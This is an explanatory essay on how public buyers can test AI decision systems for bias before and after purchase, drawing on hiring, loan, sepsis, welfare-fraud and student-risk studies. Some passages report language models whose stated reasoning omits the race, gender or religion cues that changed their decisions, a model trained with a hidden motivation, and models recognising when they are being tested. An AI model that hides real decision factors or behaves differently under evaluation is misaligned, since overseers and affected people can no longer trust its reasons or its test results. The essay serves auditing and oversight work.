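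A buyer who tested one of these models with a short, tidy prompt would have concluded that it was fair. The experiments still left out parts of real hiring, such as detailed job descriptions, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Buyers should therefore test the current model with their own full prompt, and test again if they change the prompt.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender as a factor. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed when only the signal of race or gender changed, but it didn't acknowledge this factor in its reasoning for any of them.

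Karvonen and Marks suggest that a chain of thought may be more faithful when a model needs it to solve a hard problem. Screening a résumé isn't that kind of problem, because most résumés contain enough to justify either decision. The same is probably true of many letters about benefit claims.

### Searching for biases that the reasons leave out

The town might suspect the address in a claimant's letter, but not the style of writing. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed an automated search that doesn't need a list of suspects:

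1. A language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests characteristics that might affect the decision.
2. For each characteristic, it writes two versions of many cases, one that emphasises the characteristic and one that removes or reduces it.
3. The model under test decides both versions and gives its reasons.
4. The search reports the characteristic if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, and if the reasons cite it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

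For step 4, the researchers use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different decisions. Suppose the town submits 1,000 claims in two versions, formal and informal. In 60 pairs the model recommends investigating only the informal version, and in 20 only the formal one. Informal writing then raises the investigation rate by (60 − 20) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points. The test statistic is

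(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

If style had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Someone who tests many characteristics will find some large values by chance, so the threshold has to rise. With 50 characteristics, the threshold would be about 10.8, and a statistic of 20 would still exceed it. The search also drops unpromising characteristics early and stops testing those whose effect is already clear, which saves about a third of the queries.

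Arcuschin and colleagues applied the search to seven language models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. They found the race and gender biases that Karvonen and Marks had identified by hand, though smaller, at about 3 to 5 points. They also found effects nobody had specified in advance. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 points more often when the application suggested good English, and 4.4 points more often when its tone was formal. Either might act as a proxy for national origin, but a lender that tested only names and pronouns could miss both.

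Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its stated reasons, the same debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem for the rejected application but was outweighed by good credit for the approved one. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Religion appeared as a factor in its reasons for only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

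To test the search, the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias without mentioning it in its reasons. The search found 85% of these biases. It can't find a bias that wasn't suggested in the first step, and the rewritten cases may differ in more than the intended characteristic. A quality check for such unintended differences removed 42% of the suggested characteristics.

A less obvious weakness of the 30% rule is that it counts a characteristic as cited even when the reason dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasons often mentioned applicants' demographics, sometimes only to dismiss them, so the search excluded many of the model's possible biases. A buyer worried about unequal treatment should look at every characteristic that shifts decisions, whether or not the reasons mention it.

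Paired cases also keep everything else in the letter the same, so they show the effect of one characteristic but not the total gap between groups whose letters differ in many ways. To measure the total gap, the town needs claims from both groups. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), a model passes such an audit if the estimated gap in decisions is within a tolerance τ chosen by whoever commissions the audit.

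The estimate needs a lot of data if the tolerance is small. With 200 claims per group and investigation rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is 5 percentage points, so the town couldn't reliably enforce a 5-point limit. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 5,000 claims per group. In the example with formal and informal letters, 1,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.9 points, because most of the variation between claims cancels out within each pair.

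Researchers are trying to reduce the number of queries each auditor has to make. *Audit Me If You Can* starts with a sample spread across the groups, then uses the answers to choose more informative queries. In two case studies, it needed substantially fewer queries than three other sampling methods. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* has users of the same service audit it together. Several towns could share the work this way if they used the same version of the model and similar instructions.

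### Tools that read internal activity

While a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations, which may contain information missing from the model's stated reasons. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, for example, improved most when they had access to a single hidden layer.

Karvonen and Marks used activations to reduce the bias they had found. They ran short invented scenarios through four open-weight models, changing the race or gender of the person described, and calculated the average activation for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the activations vary with race or gender. Their intervention then changes every activation v to

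v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If one group averages 2 and the other 6, b is 4, and the intervention sets every activation's position to 4. The groups then no longer differ along this direction, although other traces of race or gender may remain.

This usually reduced the gap in interview rates to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked for candidates identified only by college, even though the researchers had found the directions without using any colleges. That is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college names. But the method lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by between 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A customer of GPT-4o or Claude couldn't have used it, because it requires changing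 the model's calculations while the model runs.

Other tools translate activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study. The second receives an activation from the first and writes a description of it. The third tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry much of the information in the activation.

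In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that descriptions of a model's activations mention traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context reveals them. Such a description could warn the town that the model has guessed a claimant's background. It wouldn't prove that the guess affected the recommendation, so the town would still need to change the relevant details and compare the answers.

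Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. The motivation caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor with the tool identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data that had caused it. With other tools, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time.

The tool's descriptions also suggested that models often recognise when they are being tested. Signs of this appeared on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, artificial cases could mislead a buyer, which is another reason for the town to use realistic letters.

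The descriptions can be wrong. Some mention phrases that weren't in the text, which a reader can catch by checking the text, but false statements about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. So Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of compute because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation.

According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at explaining models completely, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The team changed its focus partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it out and partly because Anthropic increasingly has to investigate unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Explaining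 a model's mechanisms fully has proved difficult. Tools that translate activations into text have been more successful, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Customers of a closed service normally have no access to the model's activations, so they depend on the provider to run these tools and report the results. Anthropic has released versions of its translator for several open-weight models, which a town could use if it ran one of those models itself and had staff who knew how.

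## The argument that explanation after purchase comes too late

Many of the town's checks would work better once it was using the product. By then it would have real claims and letters to test, its own records to compare with the vendor's answers, and staff who knew the system. It would also have signed the contract. This timing is the basis of an argument against relying on post-hoc explanation when buying a model:

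1. Only evidence that a buyer has before the award can guide the award.
2. Before the award, buyers usually lack what explanation tools need: query access, data on their own population, skilled staff and time.
3. After adoption, findings seldom reverse the decision to buy, and the adjustments that are still possible do not reliably remove skew.

If all three are true, an explanation that arrives after a purchase cannot guide the purchase and can correct it only weakly.

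The argument builds on others' case for screening AI systems before governments buy them. Rubenstein (2020), in *Acquiring Ethical Algorithmic Governance*, expects lawsuits to expose some unlawful systems, but argues that agencies can do much of this screening more efficiently during procurement, before anyone is harmed. Rubenstein's *Federal Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes that a team of technical, legal and subject experts assess the risks before each purchase, and that the responsible official sign the assessment. The agency would then ask all bidders about their tests for discrimination, the biases they know of and whether they would allow independent audits, and compare the answers. Rubenstein thinks an agency that can't assemble such a team should probably not buy an AI system for sensitive uses.

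Rubenstein responds in The Regulatory Review to the obvious objection that these assessments would slow purchases down. He says this is partly the point, because they make time for deliberation that might otherwise come too late. Sarkesian and Doty (2021), in *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, also want to use federal purchasing to make AI tools fairer. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* agrees that procurement is one of the few levers governments have, but warns that reforms will fall short if they ignore how officials make purchases in practice.

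One can argue for early screening and still accept that evidence gathered after purchase can be useful. Rubenstein calls acquiring AI "not a one-time decision", since an agency has to keep testing a system throughout its life. The claim that findings made after a purchase do little to correct it therefore needs its own evidence.

### Decisions that come after the award

The town can't use next year's evidence to award a contract this year, so the first premise is true of any single award. But buyers also decide later whether to start using the system, renew the contract, or take up an option to extend it on agreed terms. A buyer can also divide a contract into stages and pay for the next stage only if the last one went well.

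Suppose the town handles 1,000 claims a year, 900 of them honest. The vendor's model would lead it to investigate 450 of the honest ones each year, most of them from group A. The town discovers the skew at the end of the first year. If it signed for five years and can't leave, it will investigate 2,250 honest claims in total. If it signed for one year with four yearly options, it can stop using the model after 450. The town gets the evidence at the same time in both cases, but under the second contract it can use it to avoid 1,800 investigations of honest claims.

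A law can also require a buyer to re-examine a system. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. However, a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, cited by Galdón-Clavell (2026) in *Applied and Filtered*, found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit report. Setting a date for re-examining a system doesn't ensure that anyone does so, or that the public can see the result.

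Evidence that one buyer gathers after a purchase can also help another buyer that hasn't yet chosen a system. If the town published its investigation rates, a neighbouring town that was still comparing bids could use them. This matters most when governments piggyback on each other's contracts.

Early evidence doesn't guarantee a better decision either. Kenya's health authority launched its premium-setting model days after a consultancy warned that the model was inequitable.

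The second premise describes what buyers usually do, which can change. A town probably won't get query access and testing time unless it asks for them in its call for bids. If it does ask, it may get them, so the premise may not hold for every purchase.

### Epic's sepsis model

Evidence that arrives after a system has been bought can still have an effect, but it works slowly, as the history of one medical model shows. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

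In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.63 (guessing gives 0.5), substantially worse than Epic had reported. The hospital stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), so the results appeared more than a year and a half after the last of them.

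*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms. Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A buyer who asked only for the AUROC would have received an accurate figure, but for the wrong definition of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations at different hospitals in which the AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

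Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems:

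| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the four sites | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model caught 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version addressed several of the earlier criticisms, so the late findings probably helped to improve it, although the timing alone doesn't prove this. Hospitals were slow to drop version 1. All four health systems used it to trigger alerts until they switched. At Michigan, one of the four, data on version 2 begin in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their criticism. In August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1, while 95 used version 2.

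The problem was accuracy more than differences between groups. Wong and colleagues also checked version 2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group.

Their results also show that what one buyer can learn from another is limited. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to act on scores of 14 or more out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use a cut-off of 37. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss far more patients or receive far more alerts than it expected. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital run its own validation.

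A system in use can influence the evidence used to judge it, a problem that doesn't arise in early tests. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders. The alert can therefore help create the diagnosis that makes it look correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The town would have a similar problem if it judged the fraud model only by the claims the model had flagged for investigation.

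### Adjusting the scores without the vendor

A buyer that keeps a skewed model may still be able to change how it uses the scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of doing this at a public college in Ontario. The college used a commercial platform to identify new students at risk of not completing their programmes, so that advisers could contact them. Staff could add data but couldn't change the algorithms the platform chose.

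The researchers couldn't run their experiments on the working system. Instead they built a replica of the same general type, a model made of many decision trees, from the records of 168,550 first-semester students. Of these students, 97,599 were domestic and 70,951 international. The researchers trained the replica on half of the records, used a quarter to calibrate it and to set up the adjustments, and kept the remaining 42,138 for the final test. They then acted as if they were the college, which could see the scores but not inspect or retrain the model. These are the six adjustments:

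- GetFair searches for one cut-off for everybody that balances fairness against accuracy.
- Decoupled classifiers convert scores into predictions with a separate formula for each group.
- Reject option changes only borderline predictions, in favour of a group that somebody has labelled as deprived.
- Modification with bias scores (MBS) reverses a prediction if its estimated bias exceeds a limit.
- Bias mitigation uses a surrogate to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some predictions accordingly.
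- Group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP), as the researchers adapted it, gives each group its own cut-off and aims to predict success for half of every group.

Before any adjustment, the model flagged 24.4% of domestic students and 8.4% of international students. The table below gives the results for each method. A student counts as missed if they were unsuccessful (they withdrew, failed or transferred) and the model had not flagged them.

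| Method | Predictions changed | Domestic flagged | International flagged | Domestic missed | International missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| GetFair | 942 | 20.6% | 8.4% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 0 | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 1,141 | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| MBS | 76 | 24.4% | 8.8% | 43.8% | 55.1% |
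| Bias mitigation | 706 | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| GBCP | 15,485 | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

Only GBCP came close to equal rates, and it did so by flagging more than half of the students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term. GBCP also flagged half of the international students who went on to succeed, up from 2%.

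Reject option and bias mitigation widened the gap in flagging. Both treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already flagged them less often. Bias mitigation predicted success for another 706 of them, so the share of unsuccessful international students whom advisers would miss rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. The researchers then tried favouring the group with the lower predicted success rate instead. Bias mitigation now changed nothing, while reject option cut the gap to 8.6 points but missed more unsuccessful domestic students, 49.9% instead of 43.8%.

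Flagging a struggling student may get them help, but flagging one who is doing well may make them feel stigmatised and takes an adviser's time from someone else. *Fairness Theatre* therefore examines both kinds of error. MBS almost closed the gap between men and women in the share of successful students the model recognised, from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, but it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of unsuccessful women the model missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the share of unsuccessful men from 40.6% to 73.4%. McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" to describe results like this, where the measure on a college's dashboard improves while the errors that students experience get worse or stay the same.

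Results were also poor for students whose gender the college had recorded as unknown, a category that combined non-binary students with those who had given no answer. Without any adjustment, the model correctly identified 67% of the successful students in this group, compared with more than 93% of successful men and women. No method helped this group much without also reclassifying large numbers of other students. The test data included only 42 students in the group, so these figures are very uncertain. The model flagged 21.3% of students under 25 and about 9% of those aged 25 and over, and most of the methods made little difference to this.

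The study covers only one college, and the researchers had no production data to check whether the replica's scores resembled the vendor's. The data did not include race, ethnicity or disability. Some students may have succeeded because an earlier warning had brought them help, which makes the recorded outcomes an imperfect test. The two corrections that went the wrong way depended on the researchers' choice to define disadvantage by group size, and a college that knew its students might have chosen a better definition.

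The 50% target was another such choice, and it makes GBCP look worse than it had to. The unadjusted model flagged about 18% of all students in the test. Separate cut-offs that flagged 18% of each group would have equalised the rates without giving advisers more work. This might not have been fairer, because international students in the data completed their programmes more often, so the college would have moved help away from the group that needed it more.

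The study is therefore good evidence that a buyer can't rely on a standard method to remove skew, but it doesn't prove that no adjustment works. The town, for example, could change the inputs it sends. If it entered D = 0 for every claimant, the only scores would be 0.10 and 0.30. With a new cut-off of 0.30, the town would investigate everyone with late forms, which is half of each group. This would close the gap and leave the number of investigations unchanged. However, the town would still find no more fraud than by picking claims at random, so the system, though fair, would not be worth paying for.

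This works because the town has scored all four kinds of claimant and knows what the model will do. McConvey and colleagues focused on outputs partly because a buyer can't predict how an opaque model will respond to altered inputs. A cooperating vendor can do more. For example, the manufacturer of the healthcare score that underestimated Black patients' needs changed what its model predicted.

### Five years of records from an employment agency

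A buyer also has to know where a gap comes from to correct it. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, uses TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, to find candidates for employers. An agency analyst turns each vacancy into keywords and filters, the platform returns matching profiles, and the analyst draws up a shortlist for the employer. Galdón-Clavell audited about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

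The overall figures looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists for different kinds of job looked less fair:

| Kind of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
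| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Two of these ratios fall below the 80% rule of thumb. The agency also matched women to jobs with lower minimum salaries than men's in 15 of 20 sectors. Spanish candidates reached a shortlist 10.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for candidates from other EU countries. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were missing from the data, perhaps because somebody removed them when preparing the records. Candidates' skills, qualifications and experience could account for some of the differences, but the data didn't include them. Gender was also missing from 24% of the records.

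TalentClue did not give its matching rules to the agency or the auditor. The agency had kept no record of the keywords and filters its analysts used, even though the available filters included sex and age. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not tell how much of each gap came from the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates. After five years of use, the agency could not have told the vendor what to fix or known whether a different platform would do better. An attribution for the platform's rankings might have helped narrow down the causes of the gaps, but only if the agency had been able to query the platform in a controlled way and had logged its own staff's choices.

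The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed, from about 6.5 percentage points in men's favor in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022. Shortlisting became rarer for everyone over that period, falling from about 18% to about 9%, but that alone would have halved the gap to a little over 3 points. Women's chances therefore seem to have improved relative to men's as well. The reason is unknown, and the audit found no record of retraining or deliberate correction.

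This weakens the case for relying on early evidence alone. Even a flawless test before the agency started using the platform could not have described the system as it was in 2022. Galdón-Clavell recommends monitoring systems continuously and requiring vendors to provide documents, evaluation results and operational data before deployment.

### Systems that were withdrawn

Late findings do sometimes end the use of a system. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to identify possible welfare fraud until the District Court of The Hague found it unlawful in 2020. According to Galdón-Clavell, the court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The challengers therefore did not have to prove that the system treated groups unequally, which is often the hardest thing for an outsider to show. A court also doesn't have to weigh an agency's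 sunk costs or its relationship with a supplier.

Rubenstein cites the 2018 example of Amazon, which gave up an AI recruiting tool that favoured men for technical jobs. Most of the buyers discussed here are in a weaker position than Amazon, which had developed the tool itself and so had no vendor to negotiate with or contract to break.

The four health systems that replaced the first version of Epic's sepsis model are a closer comparison. They kept the same vendor, and the only change to the clinical workflow was which model triggered the alerts. Having a better model that fitted into the existing process probably made the change much easier. Leaving Epic altogether would have been a far larger task, because Epic also supplies the health record in which the model runs.

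These few cases fit the claim that late findings seldom reverse a purchase, but they can't show how often buyers withdraw a system, and nobody has measured it. An agency that lets a contract lapse has little reason to publish an account of it, while researchers can study a flawed system for as many years as it stays in use.

### Why buyers stay

Economists speak of lock-in when switching costs are so high that a buyer stays with a supplier whose product it would not choose again. To replace a system, a buyer may have to run another call for bids, move its data, connect the new product to its other software and retrain staff.

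Suppose a fairer product would save the town £30,000 a year in pointless investigations, and switching would cost £60,000, with no penalty for leaving the contract early. Before it awards the contract, the town has nothing to switch from, so it should choose the fairer product if the prices are equal. If it discovers the skew with four years left, switching still makes sense because it would save £120,000 in investigations. With one year left, switching would save only £30,000, so the town should wait for the contract to end on financial grounds. The same evidence leads to a different decision because the town gets it later. This calculation leaves out the harm to people investigated for no good reason, which would give the town more reason to switch.

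Staff may also come to rely on the system. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model without sending alerts to doctors, but this wasn't feasible because the hospitals depended on the model for patient care. Reliance therefore made the evidence harder to collect as well as harder to act on. After three years of working from the vendor's list, the town's inspectors might no longer have another way to choose which claims to check.

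A sunk cost is money or effort that the buyer can't recover. It should not affect what the buyer does next, and the £60,000 calculation rightly ignores what the town has already paid. People often find it hard to ignore sunk costs, especially when stopping would mean admitting a mistake in public. None of the studies here measured this difficulty. It might help explain why Kenya's authority went ahead despite the warning, but the authority may also have thought that any delay would be worse.

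Finally, the contract may not allow the buyer to investigate or leave. The Ontario researchers describe vendor contracts that generally forbid customers to see or modify the model. Rubenstein points out that US federal rules generally don't require sellers of commercial software to give the government rights to use or modify it beyond those both sides agree on. In The Regulatory Review, Rubenstein adds that an agency buying a product off the shelf may therefore lose the chance to meet its legal and operational needs, both at the time of purchase and later. McConvey and colleagues cite research in which technical complexity and uncooperative vendors made even formal audit rights ineffective, and note that a single college has little bargaining power in a market with few suppliers.

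Unlike the other causes of lock-in, contract terms can be changed easily, but only before the buyer signs. The town could ask for one-year options instead of a five-year term, the right to keep sending test cases, a new test after every update, and the right to leave without penalty if the gap in investigation rates exceeds an agreed limit. It can ask for all of these before anyone has explained the model. An explanation produced in the second year would then be much more useful, because the town could still act on it.

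## What a buyer can find out before signing

Good contract terms limit the damage if the town discovers a skew late, but it would be better to discover it before signing. The second premise of the argument about timing is that buyers usually can't do this, because they lack query access, data on their own population, skilled staff and time. Research on US public bodies suggests that this fairly describes most purchases today. Early testing may still be possible, because measuring a gap between groups requires much less than explaining a model.

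### What vendors disclose

Buyers often start with documents. The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public bodies as members, wrote an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors about their product, its data and its performance. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two reviewers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive).

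Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and 10 the middle one. One vendor wrote only that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images". Even vendors who gave better answers rarely said which people or places the data represented, so a town couldn't judge whether the model suited its own residents.

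More than half of the FactSheets (21) contained no performance results. Of these, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Other vendors gave numbers that a buyer can't interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported results came from a public dataset, which makes it hard to compare products.

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. The coalition publishes FactSheets in a searchable registry, and several vendors saw them mainly as a way to attract customers, but worried about legal risk and about helping competitors. The coalition mostly checks whether a FactSheet is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers. A vague answer can still be a useful starting point. If a vendor writes that human reviewers deal with bias, the buyer can ask who the reviewers are and what they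 check.

Asking the vendor directly doesn't always work. Three of the city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed said vendors had refused to provide accuracy figures by demographic group, which are close to what the town needs. Employees who do get figures may not know how to judge them. A privacy manager said her department asks vendors for their R² but doesn't know what value would be good enough.

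A vendor's refusal to disclose information can also help a buyer decide, if someone has the authority to act on it. In one city, a vendor told the official in charge of data that basic facts about its model's performance were proprietary. City policy required an AI review before any purchase, and she decided not to buy. In other cities the reviewers couldn't block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards.

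### What public buyers check

Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews in seven mostly large or medium-sized cities that cities get most of their AI without a formal call for bids. This is an impression rather than a count. If it is right, a rule that applies only to calls for bids will miss most purchases. Three of the cities had therefore set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools. One city built the review into the software that handles all its purchasing, so staff can't easily bypass it.

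Federal agencies have larger budgets than cities but face similar problems. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and interviewed officials at those agencies and a fifth, the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five had difficulty working out how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, staff buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to write good criteria for comparing bids because they had too few technical experts.

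The disaster agency FEMA wanted a tool to help communities plan for natural hazards. A new contract would have taken too long, so the agency used an existing one, which meant it couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

Some agencies tested products before making a large commitment. Maven, a military programme that looks for potential targets in images, gave several vendors small contracts so that it could try their products. GSA tested several language models for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal staff. A small trial contract could also help cities that can't get past a vendor's paywall without signing something.

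An agency that has awarded a contract can still stop the system before adopting it. Veterans Affairs retired its system for detecting suicidal thinking before production because the system didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so they can't show how common such decisions are.

GAO also found that the agencies were losing much of what they learned. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected further errors in regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor but kept no record for other FEMA staff. FEMA later extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months but has since retired the system.

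### A test on the town's own claims

The town already has one thing that the second premise says buyers lack, which is data on its own population. It has years of past claims and can ask every shortlisted vendor to score a sample of them. The test could work like this:

1. The town draws a random sample of past claims from each group.
2. Inspectors establish which of the claims were honest. Past investigations aren't enough for this, because they cover only the claims that somebody chose to check.
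3. The vendor's model scores the claims, and the town applies the cut-off it plans to use.
4. The town works out what share of the honest claimants in each group the model would have sent for investigation.

The second step is the most expensive. The town can skip it if it only wants to compare overall investigation rates, which would be enough to show that the model flags 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The town still needs to know each claimant's group, and if it has never recorded this, it may have to ask claimants or estimate it.

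The vendor shouldn't see the outcomes or the group labels, since it could use them to adjust its answers. OMB tells federal agencies to consider building a test environment on their own networks. Running the model on the town's computers would also keep the claimants' records there.

### How many claims the test needs

A small sample can reveal a large gap but easily miss a moderate one. Suppose the true false-alarm rates (the false positive rates) are p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other. The number of honest claimants needed from each group is approximately

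n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference if there is no real one. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size.

For rates of 25% and 20%, the term in square brackets is 0.1875 + 0.16 = 0.3475. Dividing by 0.05² gives 139, and multiplying by 7.85 (the first term, before rounding) gives about 1,100. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

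| False-alarm rates in the two groups | Honest claimants needed per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7 |
| 40% and 20% | 80 |
| 30% and 20% | 290 |
| 25% and 20% | 1,100 |
| 22% and 20% | 6,500 |

The first row is the vendor's model. The formula isn't reliable for samples as small as seven, but 30 honest claimants from each group would leave very little doubt about a gap that large. Even a small town could check that many claims before it signs.

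Finding a gap of five points is much harder. With about 450 honest claimants a year in each group, the town would need almost two and a half years of claims. If one group made up only a tenth of claimants, the town would need about 12 years. Taking more claims from the larger group could at best roughly halve the number needed from the smaller one. Pooling claims with other towns would also help.

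A buyer can also use the calculation to judge a vendor's own test. If a vendor reports that it compared 100 honest people from each group and found no significant difference, that is weak evidence of fairness. If the true false-alarm rates were 30% and 20%, a test of that size would miss the gap more than half the time.

### Comparing bidders on the same claims

Johnson and colleagues found that vendors measured performance on their own private datasets, so cities couldn't compare the results. A side-by-side trial solves this by giving every bidder the same claims. It also needs fewer claims than separate tests would, because differences between the claims affect all the bidders alike.

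The town could compare its first vendor with the competitor whose formula is 0.10 + 0.30L + 0.40D. With a cut-off of 0.35, the competitor's model flags everyone except people outside the North whose forms were on time. The trial should also include an alternative that doesn't use the product, such as checking half of all claims at random:

| Option | Honest claimants investigated, group A | Honest claimants investigated, group B | All claims investigated |
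|---|---|---|---|
| First vendor | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Competitor | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The competitor's gap is half as large, at 30 points instead of 60, but with its model the town would investigate more honest people in both groups. The town would still choose that model if it scored the models only on the size of the gap. The last row suggests that the town should buy neither, since 10% of investigations find fraud under all three options.

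The town has to announce the trial in the call for bids, or it may not be able to use the results in its decision. If a vendor declines to take part, the town can treat that as a reason not to buy.

### Amsterdam's pilot

A model that does well on past claims may do worse on new ones. One precaution is a silent trial, in which the model scores cases but the scores affect no one. Amsterdam ran such a test on a welfare-fraud model, then a live pilot that led the city to abandon the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests in detail, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the wider story.

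The model, called Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them to find real problems. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender, age and postcode.

For the silent test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city had decided to compare the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. By this measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

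The city also tested its caseworkers, which buyers rarely do. The caseworkers' mistakes showed the opposite pattern, falling more often on Dutch nationals and women.

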